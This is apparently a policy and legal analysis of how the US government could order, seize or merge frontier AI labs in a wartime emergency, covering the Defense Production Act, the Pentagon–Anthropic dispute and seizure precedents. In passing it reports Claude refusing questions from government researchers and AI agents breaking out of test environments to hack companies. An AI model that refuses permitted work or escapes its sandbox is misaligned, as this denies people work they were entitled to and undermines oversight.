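In the second case, the lab could still serve all its customers, but it would have to cut training and research by 86 percent. A lab inside the cloud company would lose nothing, so a rated order could give Google DeepMind a large advantage over a competitor that rented from Google, even if nobody in government intended it.

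The Pentagon would pay the cloud company its normal price. At $2 per chip-hour, using 400,000 chips for a year would cost about $7 billion. The lab would very likely stop paying for the chips it had lost, saving it $4 billion a year in the second case. Since the lab would also keep its customers, the order might help it survive but make it fall behind in research.

If a defense-production order made a cloud company break its contract with a lab, the lab would probably get no compensation. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act should protect the cloud company if the lab sued it. Suing the government would also be difficult. In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's output, and a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract for steel plate. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

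The lab would still choose which customers to serve, what to train on its remaining chips, how to test its models and when to release them. It would also keep its weights, since the order covers only chips. But the Pentagon would need models to run on the chips it ordered, and a second rated order could require the lab to supply them. The lab and the Pentagon would then have to agree on how the armed forces could use the models, as Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to do in 2026.

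### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon more uses than ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

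Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to put similar language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

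Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. At the meeting where he made his threats, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation would understandably reject that arrangement.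 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. The argument is strongest when the armed forces depend on a single supplier, but by Hegseth's own account they had many others in 2026.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

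Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Lawfare, a legal news site, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour after Trump's post and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, if applied literally, could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computers and from the marketplaces that bring in almost half its revenue.

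The formal designations came in early March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a sensitive system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) has a broader definition that covers "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts and sued in both on March 9.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused section 3252. She also found that this law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott the company. Her evidence included an email Michael sent on March 4, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very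 close". Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had feared sabotage.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's FASCSA designation 2–1. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. That evidence looks weak beside the California record, which shows that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also decided that the designation resulted from a refused contract term, not from Anthropic's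 public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

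An earlier order in the case is a better guide to what courts would do after a catastrophe. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a war with China, judges would probably defer to the government even more than the court did during that conflict, the war with Iran.

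The dispute may also affect Congress's willingness to renew the act. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Their party will control both houses from January.

### Can an order compel a product that a lab doesn't sell?

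Hegseth never issued the order, so no court decided whether it would have been legal. Rozenshtein separates two demands Hegseth might have made, one for the existing Claude without the two contractual limits and one for a Claude retrained without the safeguards Anthropic had built into it.

On the first demand, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, because Claude's weights are the same under any contract. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it has never sold Claude to anyone without them. The rules let a company reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but they also let the Commerce Department override the rejection. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

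The second demand is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government can point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, also believe they can make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had wanted this, it should have said so clearly. Courts have recently taken a similar view of other broad claims of executive power, as when the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

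The government has claimed the power to order a company to make a product it has never sold. In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. But GM was already preparing to make them with a ventilator company, and it soon signed a contract for 30,000. It had no reason to challenge the order, so the case doesn't show whether the government actually has this power.

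The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a closer comparison, because Apple objected to weakening its own product. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, ruling that Congress had not granted such a power. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel production. The government would therefore start from a stronger legal position against a lab than it had against Apple.

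Anthropic could also argue that retraining would violate its freedom of speech. On this view, a developer makes editorial choices when it decides what its model will and won't do, and the government can't force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about how an algorithm selects content are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

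In the California case, the government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Judge Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic had spoken publicly about the dispute, so she did not have to decide whether training a model is itself speech. Against a retraining order, the government would probably say that it was buying a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake a classified military system's answers for Anthropic's opinions. It could cite a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters, because hosting them didn't make the universities endorse their message. This argument seems fairly strong for a separate military model, but it would be weaker if the government wanted to change the Claude that the public uses.

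A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. Even if the company lost, the government might not get a good model. The act binds companies but doesn't let the president draft their engineers, who could resign. The government would also struggle to prove that a company had retrained a model badly on purpose. Officials might prefer to ask a more willing lab, or to obtain the weights and remove the safeguards themselves, which takes far less computing than training a new model. Obtaining the weights could require seizing them, which Title I doesn't authorize.

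The government may be able to get what it wants without winning any of these arguments. Anthropic could afford to refuse in February because the agreement was worth only a tiny part of its revenue. For a lab that had lost half its customers and had five months of cash left, a large rated order might be the only new revenue available, and its managers would have little reason to fight over the terms.

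## Could the government seize a lab and run it?

If a lab refused a wartime order, the government could try to take possession of its property and run the lab. American presidents did this to railroads, telephone companies and dozens of factories during the two world wars. They usually left the managers in place and later gave the property back. Ukraine went further in 2022 by taking the shares of five companies.

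### Earlier seizures

| Seizure | Trigger | Legal basis | Who managed | What owners got | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–20 | Freight jams that held up war supplies | A 1916 law on transport in wartime | Railroad executives, working for a new federal agency | Their average operating income from the three years to June 1917 | March 1, 1920 |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918–19 | The threat of a telegraph strike | A resolution of Congress in July 1918 | Mostly the same managers, under the postmaster general | Payments by contract, enough to cover interest and the usual dividends | End of July 1919 |
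| US factories and mines, 1941–45 | Mostly labor disputes | At first powers the president claimed for himself, later laws of 1940 and 1943 | Mostly the same managers, under a military or civilian official | Often the company's own profits, sometimes damages years later | Mostly within months |
| Five Ukrainian companies, 2022 | The army's need for fuel, engines and vehicles | A 2012 law on property under martial law | New managers chosen by the state | A promise of return or payment after martial law ends | None by 2025 |

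The railroads are the closest precedent for taking over a whole industry that was short of money. Rates fixed by law had pushed many of them into receivership as early as 1915, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. At the end of 1916, they were also short more than 114,000 freight cars (Financial History, 2024). President Wilson's new agency filled its senior posts with experienced railroad managers and told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies (Financial History, 2024). They could then run the tracks as one network and share freight cars.

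The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms three months after the takeover of the railroads. The government kept any profit above the guaranteed income and had to return each railroad in about the condition it was in when taken. The government could order a company to expand and charge the company for the work. No railroad could raise its dividend without the president's approval. If an owner disputed the payment, the government could advance up to 90 percent of its own estimate while three referees, and then a court, settled the rest. In all, the government spent $1.12 billion, mostly on improvements and equipment, according to *Railroad Administration, U.S.*

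The telephone companies benefited from their seizure. AT&T negotiated a contract that protected its dividends and paid it a share of revenue. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had long wanted public ownership, but once in charge he raised rates, which customers resented. The war ended less than four months after he took control, and Congress soon made him give the companies back.

The government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to WestExec, a consulting firm. Most of these seizures were narrow. In *Executive Order 9473*, Roosevelt (1944) ordered the Army to take over International Nickel's plants around Huntington, West Virginia, and return them within 60 days after output recovered. Another order that year, for plants in Toledo, told the secretary of war to let the managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible".

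Two cases went less smoothly. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office because he wouldn't cooperate with the officials taking over the company. In April 1942 the Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical, a badly run aircraft maker, and brought in new managers before handing it back about a month later. Brewster still performed poorly, and the Navy canceled its contract in 1944.

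Ukraine's case comes closest to nationalization, because the Defense Ministry received shares instead of temporary possession. The companies were Motor Sich (aircraft engines), AvtoKrAZ (trucks), Zaporizhtransformator (electrical transformers) and the oil companies Ukrnafta and Ukrtatnafta. Police had arrested the head of Motor Sich two weeks earlier on suspicion of helping Russia. The state already owned just over half of Ukrnafta, so there it was removing minority shareholders. A country fighting for survival can evidently take important companies and decide on payment later, but an American president would have more trouble doing so.

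### The steel mills case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is still the main precedent on when a president can seize a business. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. Hours before it began, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

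The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but government lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. They argued that the president could act on his own constitutional authority to prevent a catastrophe. On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the power to order the seizure had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it. It also held that being commander in chief didn't let the president take private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production.

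Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden. A lab would be here if it refused a valid order under one of the plant-seizure laws described below.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. The government would probably try to put the seizure of a bankrupt lab here, since Congress has never decided what should happen to one.
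3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had ignored them. A lab's lawyers would make the same argument, adding that Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

The ruling protects companies less in a catastrophe than it did in 1952. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, wrote that the situation was not comparable to an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and that he wasn't deciding what a president could do in such a case. Justice Tom Clark, also in the majority, thought that where Congress had set no procedure, the president's power depended on how grave the emergency was. Counting the three dissenters, five of the nine justices at least left open the possibility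 of seizure without a statute in a worse crisis. After a nuclear attack on American cities, a judge would probably rely on those opinions to allow one.

Congress can also approve a seizure afterward. Gordon's *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)* notes that Congress did so when Lincoln took over railroads in the Civil War and again in 1918. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress could make a seizure lawful, because only Congress could pay for it.

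Truman returned the mills within minutes of the ruling. The workers went on strike for almost two months, until he threatened to use a different law, the Selective Service Act, according to The Delaware Gazette. The part of that act that lets a president seize plants is still in force.

### What the statutes reach now

That surviving provision, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for nuclear weapons work. If a company refuses or fails to fill the order, the government may immediately seize and run its plant or other facility. Managers who willfully disobey face up to three years in prison.

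The words "or fails" matter for a lab in financial trouble. Justice Clark pointed out that earlier laws had covered only companies that refused to fill an order. The government could therefore seize the premises of a lab that wanted to fill an order but couldn't because it had lost its computers to a cloud company it hadn't paid.

For any order above $25 million, the president must notify Congress and wait 60 days. Days when Congress is on a longer break don't count, so the waiting period might never end if a nuclear attack scattered its members. The law also lets either house block the order during the wait, but that power is probably invalid because the Supreme Court struck down single-house vetoes in 1983. The waiting period itself may still be valid. The government could avoid it with a smaller order, perhaps $20 million for one copy of a model. If the lab refused, the law would let the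 government take any of the lab's facilities, regardless of the order's size.

A second law, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, has no waiting period. When the country is at war or war is imminent, the president can order products a company makes or could make, and seize a plant capable of making "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if the owner refuses. The law wouldn't apply in a pandemic, and it doesn't cover a company that is willing but unable to deliver.

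Congress wrote both laws for factories. No court has decided whether a trained model is an article, a material or a supply, or whether an office of programmers is a plant. The government's best precedent is the Montgomery Ward case. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled that the wartime seizure law covered production and didn't apply to the mail-order retailer, but an appeals court reversed him that June. Given that precedent, judges in wartime could probably also apply the laws to a company whose models help to plan air strikes.

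The other statutes fit less well:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the president can freeze such property, or confiscate it if the owner took part in hostilities or an attack against the United States. President George W. Bush used the second power in 2003 to take Iraqi government money. The president could freeze a foreign fund's shares in Anthropic. He would have a much harder time using those shares as a reason to run the company, especially since the Supreme Court refused to find tariffs in the same law.
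- The Trading with the Enemy Act is broader during a war, because the U.S. Code lets the president transfer any foreigner's property to an agency he chooses. In 1942 the government used such powers to take General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company that belonged to Germany's IG Farben, and it didn't sell the company until 1965. The independent labs have mostly American owners, so the act would reach only part of their shares.
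- Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the government to use or control "wire communication" facilities in a war or under threat of one, until at most six months after it ends, according to the U.S. Code. The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment incidental to sending messages, so the government might argue that it covers the network inside a data center. But training a model isn't communication, and the section doesn't mention staff or software. In a pandemic or other disaster without a war, the power shrinks to radio stations and some navigation devices.
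- A separate law lets the government use patented or copyrighted work without permission and pay for it afterward. It doesn't cover trade secrets, and a lab's weights are mostly that.

None of these laws lets the president buy out the shareholders of an American company against their will. Both plant-seizure laws let the government take possession of a plant and require it to pay rent. Full nationalization would need a new statute. Congress clearly has the power to pass one, since even the majority in the Korean War case said that Congress could authorize taking private property for public use.

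### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes for public use. This is normally the property's market value on the day of the taking if the taking is permanent, or its rental value if it is temporary. Compensation doesn't cover the owner's losses before that day or include gains afterward.

For an AI lab, the choice of day could be worth more than everything else in the case. Suppose that investors value a lab at $1.2 trillion. War breaks out, the markets close, and when they reopen three months later the lab is worth $150 billion. (These values are invented, and so is the rent, at 10 percent of the lab's value per year.)

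| What the government takes | If it acts just before the war | If it acts three months later |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $1.2 trillion | $150 billion |
| Two years' use of the company | $240 billion | $30 billion |

The government saves $1.05 trillion on a purchase by waiting three months. If the lab's value recovers to $700 billion four years later, the public gains $550 billion and the former owners get nothing from the recovery. Officials would have a strong reason to delay, though the lab might lose its engineers in the meantime.

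The owners would fight over both the date and the price. If the exchange was closed on the day of the taking, there would be no market price, and a court would have to estimate one from the lab's likely earnings in an unpredictable war. The owners might also argue that the government had caused the fall in value, for example by ordering cloud companies to give the lab's chips to the Pentagon. Courts generally don't let the government pay less for property because the project that requires it has reduced its value. They also don't make the government pay for a price increase caused by its own need, a rule the Supreme Court applied in 1949 to a tugboat that the Army had requisitioned in wartime. A company that owned AI chips might therefore get less for them than a desperate buyer would offer.

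A lab's value also depends on whether the government would otherwise have rescued it. When Britain nationalized the bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume all state support had been withdrawn. On that assumption the shares were worthless, so the shareholders received nothing. American courts wouldn't have to accept such an assumption, but a judge could reasonably ask what a lab with no investors and hundreds of billions in unpaid commitments was worth on its own.

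Under the railroad formula, which bases payment on past operating income, the payment for a young company like Anthropic could be zero, because it had an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Congress foresaw a similar problem in 1918 and allowed a different payment for railroads that had abnormal earnings or had recently spent money that hadn't yet produced income. Anthropic's owners would surely ask for the same treatment.

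If the government seized a lab only temporarily, it might also have to pay for the damage to the lab's business. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the laundry's customers went elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled, 5–4, that the government had to pay for the lost customers as well as for the building and machines. A lab that lost its customers during a government takeover could make the same claim.

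It is unclear who would bear a seized lab's operating losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government compensate a coal company for a wage increase it had imposed while in control of the mine. Four justices thought the government should cover all losses a business makes while the government runs it, but the fifth agreed only because the government's order had caused the loss. The difference between these two rules would be enormous for a lab losing money as fast as OpenAI might in a war.

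### Would the government get a working lab?

On paper, the government could take over a lab in an afternoon. Officials would enter the headquarters, show the managers an order and tell them to report to a government administrator. Little else might change at first, judging by Truman's steel order. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, that order let the companies' managers keep their jobs, collect and spend money in the companies' names, and pay dividends. It also kept existing contracts in force.

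In most wartime seizures, officials hardly tried to run the business themselves, which is the best answer to the claim that they could never run a frontier lab. A general in charge of a nickel plant didn't need to know how to make nickel. A government administrator could leave a lab's research to the researchers and decide only a few questions, such as which customers get priority and whether the armed forces can use a model without restrictions.

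However, the plant-seizure laws apply mainly to companies that refuse orders, whose managers are most likely to resist. At International Nickel, the Army only had to restore production after a labor dispute. If the government seized Anthropic because its managers had refused to remove safeguards from Claude, it would have to rely on those same managers to remove them or bring in outsiders who didn't know the systems. New managers don't necessarily rescue a troubled company. They didn't rescue Brewster, although it was already failing before the Navy arrived.

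The engineers might also side with their managers. Most of the factory seizures settled a dispute between workers and employers, so one side usually had something to gain from government control. A seizure over safeguards could anger both. Neither the seizure laws nor the Defense Production Act can make anyone keep working. In May 1946, Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railroad workers into the army, but the Senate refused after the House agreed. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even if the state gave it plenty of computing power, and the same is true in the United States. But many engineers would probably stay during a war with China, out of patriotism or to influence how the government used the model. The lab would lose the most engineers if the public thought the seizure was a political punishment.

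If the government seized a lab's offices, it would get few of the lab's computers. Anthropic rents most of its machines, and the plant-seizure laws cover only the facilities of the company that disobeyed. If the government kept Anthropic's contracts in force, as Truman did for the steel companies, someone would still have to pay Anthropic's computing bills. The government could instead send the cloud companies rated orders for the same machines. Either way, it would depend on the cloud companies' technicians to keep the data centers running.

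If the government wanted only the weights, it could seize the premises, copy the files and leave. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, so the owners could claim compensation, but they would struggle to prove a large loss while they could still sell the model. A court order would also come too late to stop the copying. The steel companies waited 55 days for a final ruling and got their mills back intact. After a similar wait, a lab would get its offices back, but nobody could be sure that every copy of its weights had been destroyed.

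Copies also make it hard for the government to gain exclusive control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, so officials who wanted to keep a dangerous model out of use would have to act against the cloud companies as well as Anthropic. They would also have to watch for employees who had taken a copy or remembered enough to help build a similar model elsewhere.

American law is weaker still outside the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a president who seized Google's American offices would get DeepMind's parent and perhaps its weights, but not most of its London researchers. Britain could decide to keep them there. OpenAI's partners have been building a large data center in Abu Dhabi, where the local government would control the power supply and access to the site. A close ally might cooperate, at least if it was fighting on the same side,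 but a neutral state might take the machines for itself.

Seizing a lab also brings it no new money. If a lab had lost its investors but its managers were willing to help, the government could get most of what it wanted by lending the lab money with conditions, without testing a 1948 law in court. Seizure makes more sense when a lab has money and refuses to cooperate, which in the first year of a war describes Anthropic better than OpenAI. Even then, the government would probably use seizure for a limited purpose, such as getting the weights or forcing through one disputed order, since holding the company longer would give its best people more time to leave.

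## Would the state build its own AGI project?

Seizing a lab would give the government one company's offices and files, but not its competitors' engineers or the cloud companies' machines. A state AGI project would bring all of these together. Aschenbrenner expected such a project to begin by 2027 or 2028, even without a war.

### Predictions and proposals

In "The Project", chapter IV of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). He thinks the armed forces might employ the researchers, but considers a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies more likely. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

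His main reason is espionage. He doubts any private company could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence without government help in vetting staff and guarding data centers. He also thinks no chief executive should command what could be the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that competing labs would struggle to slow down together if safety tests gave worrying results, though he isn't confident that a government would handle this well either.

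Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late and then very quickly, as it did in 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10 percent of national output within weeks of officials playing down Covid. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or proof that Chinese spies were inside the labs. But he expects technology companies to be worth $10 trillion by then, so he doesn't need to explain how a government would pay for the project in a ruined economy.

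In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). The commission, which can only advise Congress, also wanted the president to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, according to MeriTalk. It wanted the Pentagon to give the project a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings for defense orders. Companies must fill DX orders before their other rated orders.

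Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Manhattan Project comparison was therefore mostly about money and urgency. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Even people who take the idea of a national AGI project seriously see large difficulties. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which concludes that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider it unacceptably dangerous, partly because the United States would have to keep its lead without provoking a war. According to Futurism, Sam Altman has said it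 might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

### What Washington has set up

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). But the new body is a committee, while the Space Force is a military branch with its own budget and personnel. The committee's other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

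The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Its charter includes finding ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents under existing legal authority, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not work as a research laboratory. At a November 12 meeting, its members discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and similar businesses to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

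The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, mainly to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Neither body trains models or owns data centers.

The Genesis Mission comes closer to a state AI project. Trump started it in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article arguing that the mission should concentrate on curing cancer. Based on its computing bill for the coming year, Anthropic would spend that amount in about 12 days.

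Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the mood in Washington, which darkened in 2026 after AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. But the government responded by asking the labs to police themselves. In a catastrophe, the force could still be useful because its officials already know the labs' managers. Clayton also represented Barclays when it bought Lehman's assets in 2008, so he has seen how quickly a failed company's business can be sold.

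### What a catastrophe would do to the case against a project

There are good reasons to doubt that the government would merge the labs in peacetime. The Manhattan Project built an industry that hardly existed, whereas AI already has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their AI labs into the rest of their businesses, so the government would find it very hard to buy the companies or separate out their labs. Many officials also believe that competition keeps the United States ahead. The government could probably satisfy most of its security concerns with lighter measures, such as resident inspectors, approval of large training runs or seats on a lab's board.

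In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that the cost may become too great for most companies, but he prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main AI companies to a purely national project. The allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, including Dutch chipmaking equipment, Taiwanese and Korean factories, and British and Canadian researchers. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for allied governments that paid different shares of the cost. He ranks the partnership above both private and national projects for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility.

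Belfield thinks governments are more likely to treat advanced AI as a long-term challenge, like climate change, than as an emergency worth borrowing trillions for. Since investors already want to fund it, he expects Washington to bring their money into a larger project rather than replace it. A war would undermine both parts of that argument, because investors would stop funding it and governments borrow enormous sums in wartime.

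A catastrophe would affect the other premises differently:

| Premise | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Private investors will pay for frontier AI | Gone while the capital markets stay closed |
| The companies are too valuable to buy | Much weaker for an independent lab, somewhat weaker for Google or Meta |
| The companies can bargain with the government | Weaker for a lab that rents its computers, stronger for a company with working data centers |
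| Competition keeps the country ahead | Weaker if chips are too scarce for several programs |
| The state lacks the people to run a project | Stronger |
| Lighter measures would be enough | Stronger, because wartime law makes them more forceful |

A chip shortage would be the best new argument for merging the labs. As an invented example, suppose that training a frontier model takes 300,000 chips for four months, and that after the Pentagon's orders, four labs each have 100,000 chips left for training. Each lab would need a year to train its model, and the country would end up with four similar ones. If the labs pooled their chips, they could train one model in three months and use what they learned for the next. They could do this through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, so pooling might begin without a new statute.

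The government's limited capacity would still be a serious obstacle. In a war or a severe pandemic, the officials who might organize the project would also be trying to restore power, move troops or distribute medicine. After a limited nuclear exchange, some of them would be dead. But the army didn't know how to make plutonium in 1942, so it hired companies and universities that could learn. A weak state is therefore more likely to depend heavily on contractors than to give up on a project.

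The strongest remaining objection is that lighter measures may be enough. If a rated order can get the Pentagon a working model within weeks, officials don't need a merger to use AI in the war. They would need one mainly if they believed that the next model could change the war's outcome and that no lab could train it alone. During a war or pandemic that lasted only a few months, they probably wouldn't believe both.

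A catastrophe would also change the case for including allies. If a war stopped Taiwan's chip production, the project would lose that source of chips, and the United States would have more need of Dutch equipment to build replacement factories. London would still have many of Google DeepMind's researchers. However, Belfield's plan starts with an agreement and a pilot project, and increases funding gradually if the pilot works. A government at war might skip the pilot and use whatever it had at home.

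### Three ways to organize it

| Form | Owner of the computers | Employer of the researchers | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New government laboratory | The state | The state or a university | Los Alamos | It has to recruit a whole staff |
| One merged contractor | The contractor and its suppliers | The contractor | United Launch Alliance | The government has nobody else to turn to |
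| Government-owned, contractor-operated data centers | The state | The existing labs | The factories of the Defense Plant Corporation | The expertise stays with the companies |

The Manhattan Project included both the first and third forms. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers controlled the money and the sites, but contractors did most of the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the government agreed to cover its losses. Several companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee.

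The Defense Plant Corporation did the same for ordinary war production. Congress wanted new factories in 1940, but many companies feared having no use for them after the war. The corporation, a government agency, therefore built about 2,300 plants and other projects and leased them to companies, often for a nominal rent. It spent $7 billion to $9 billion, depending on what one counts. Many leases gave the company the first chance to buy the plant.

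| Site | Approximate cost | Wartime operator | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $74 million | University of California | Still a government laboratory that contractors run |
| Hanford | $390 million | DuPont | General Electric took over in 1946, and the government kept the plant |
| Oak Ridge | $1.2 billion | Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and others | The government kept the site |
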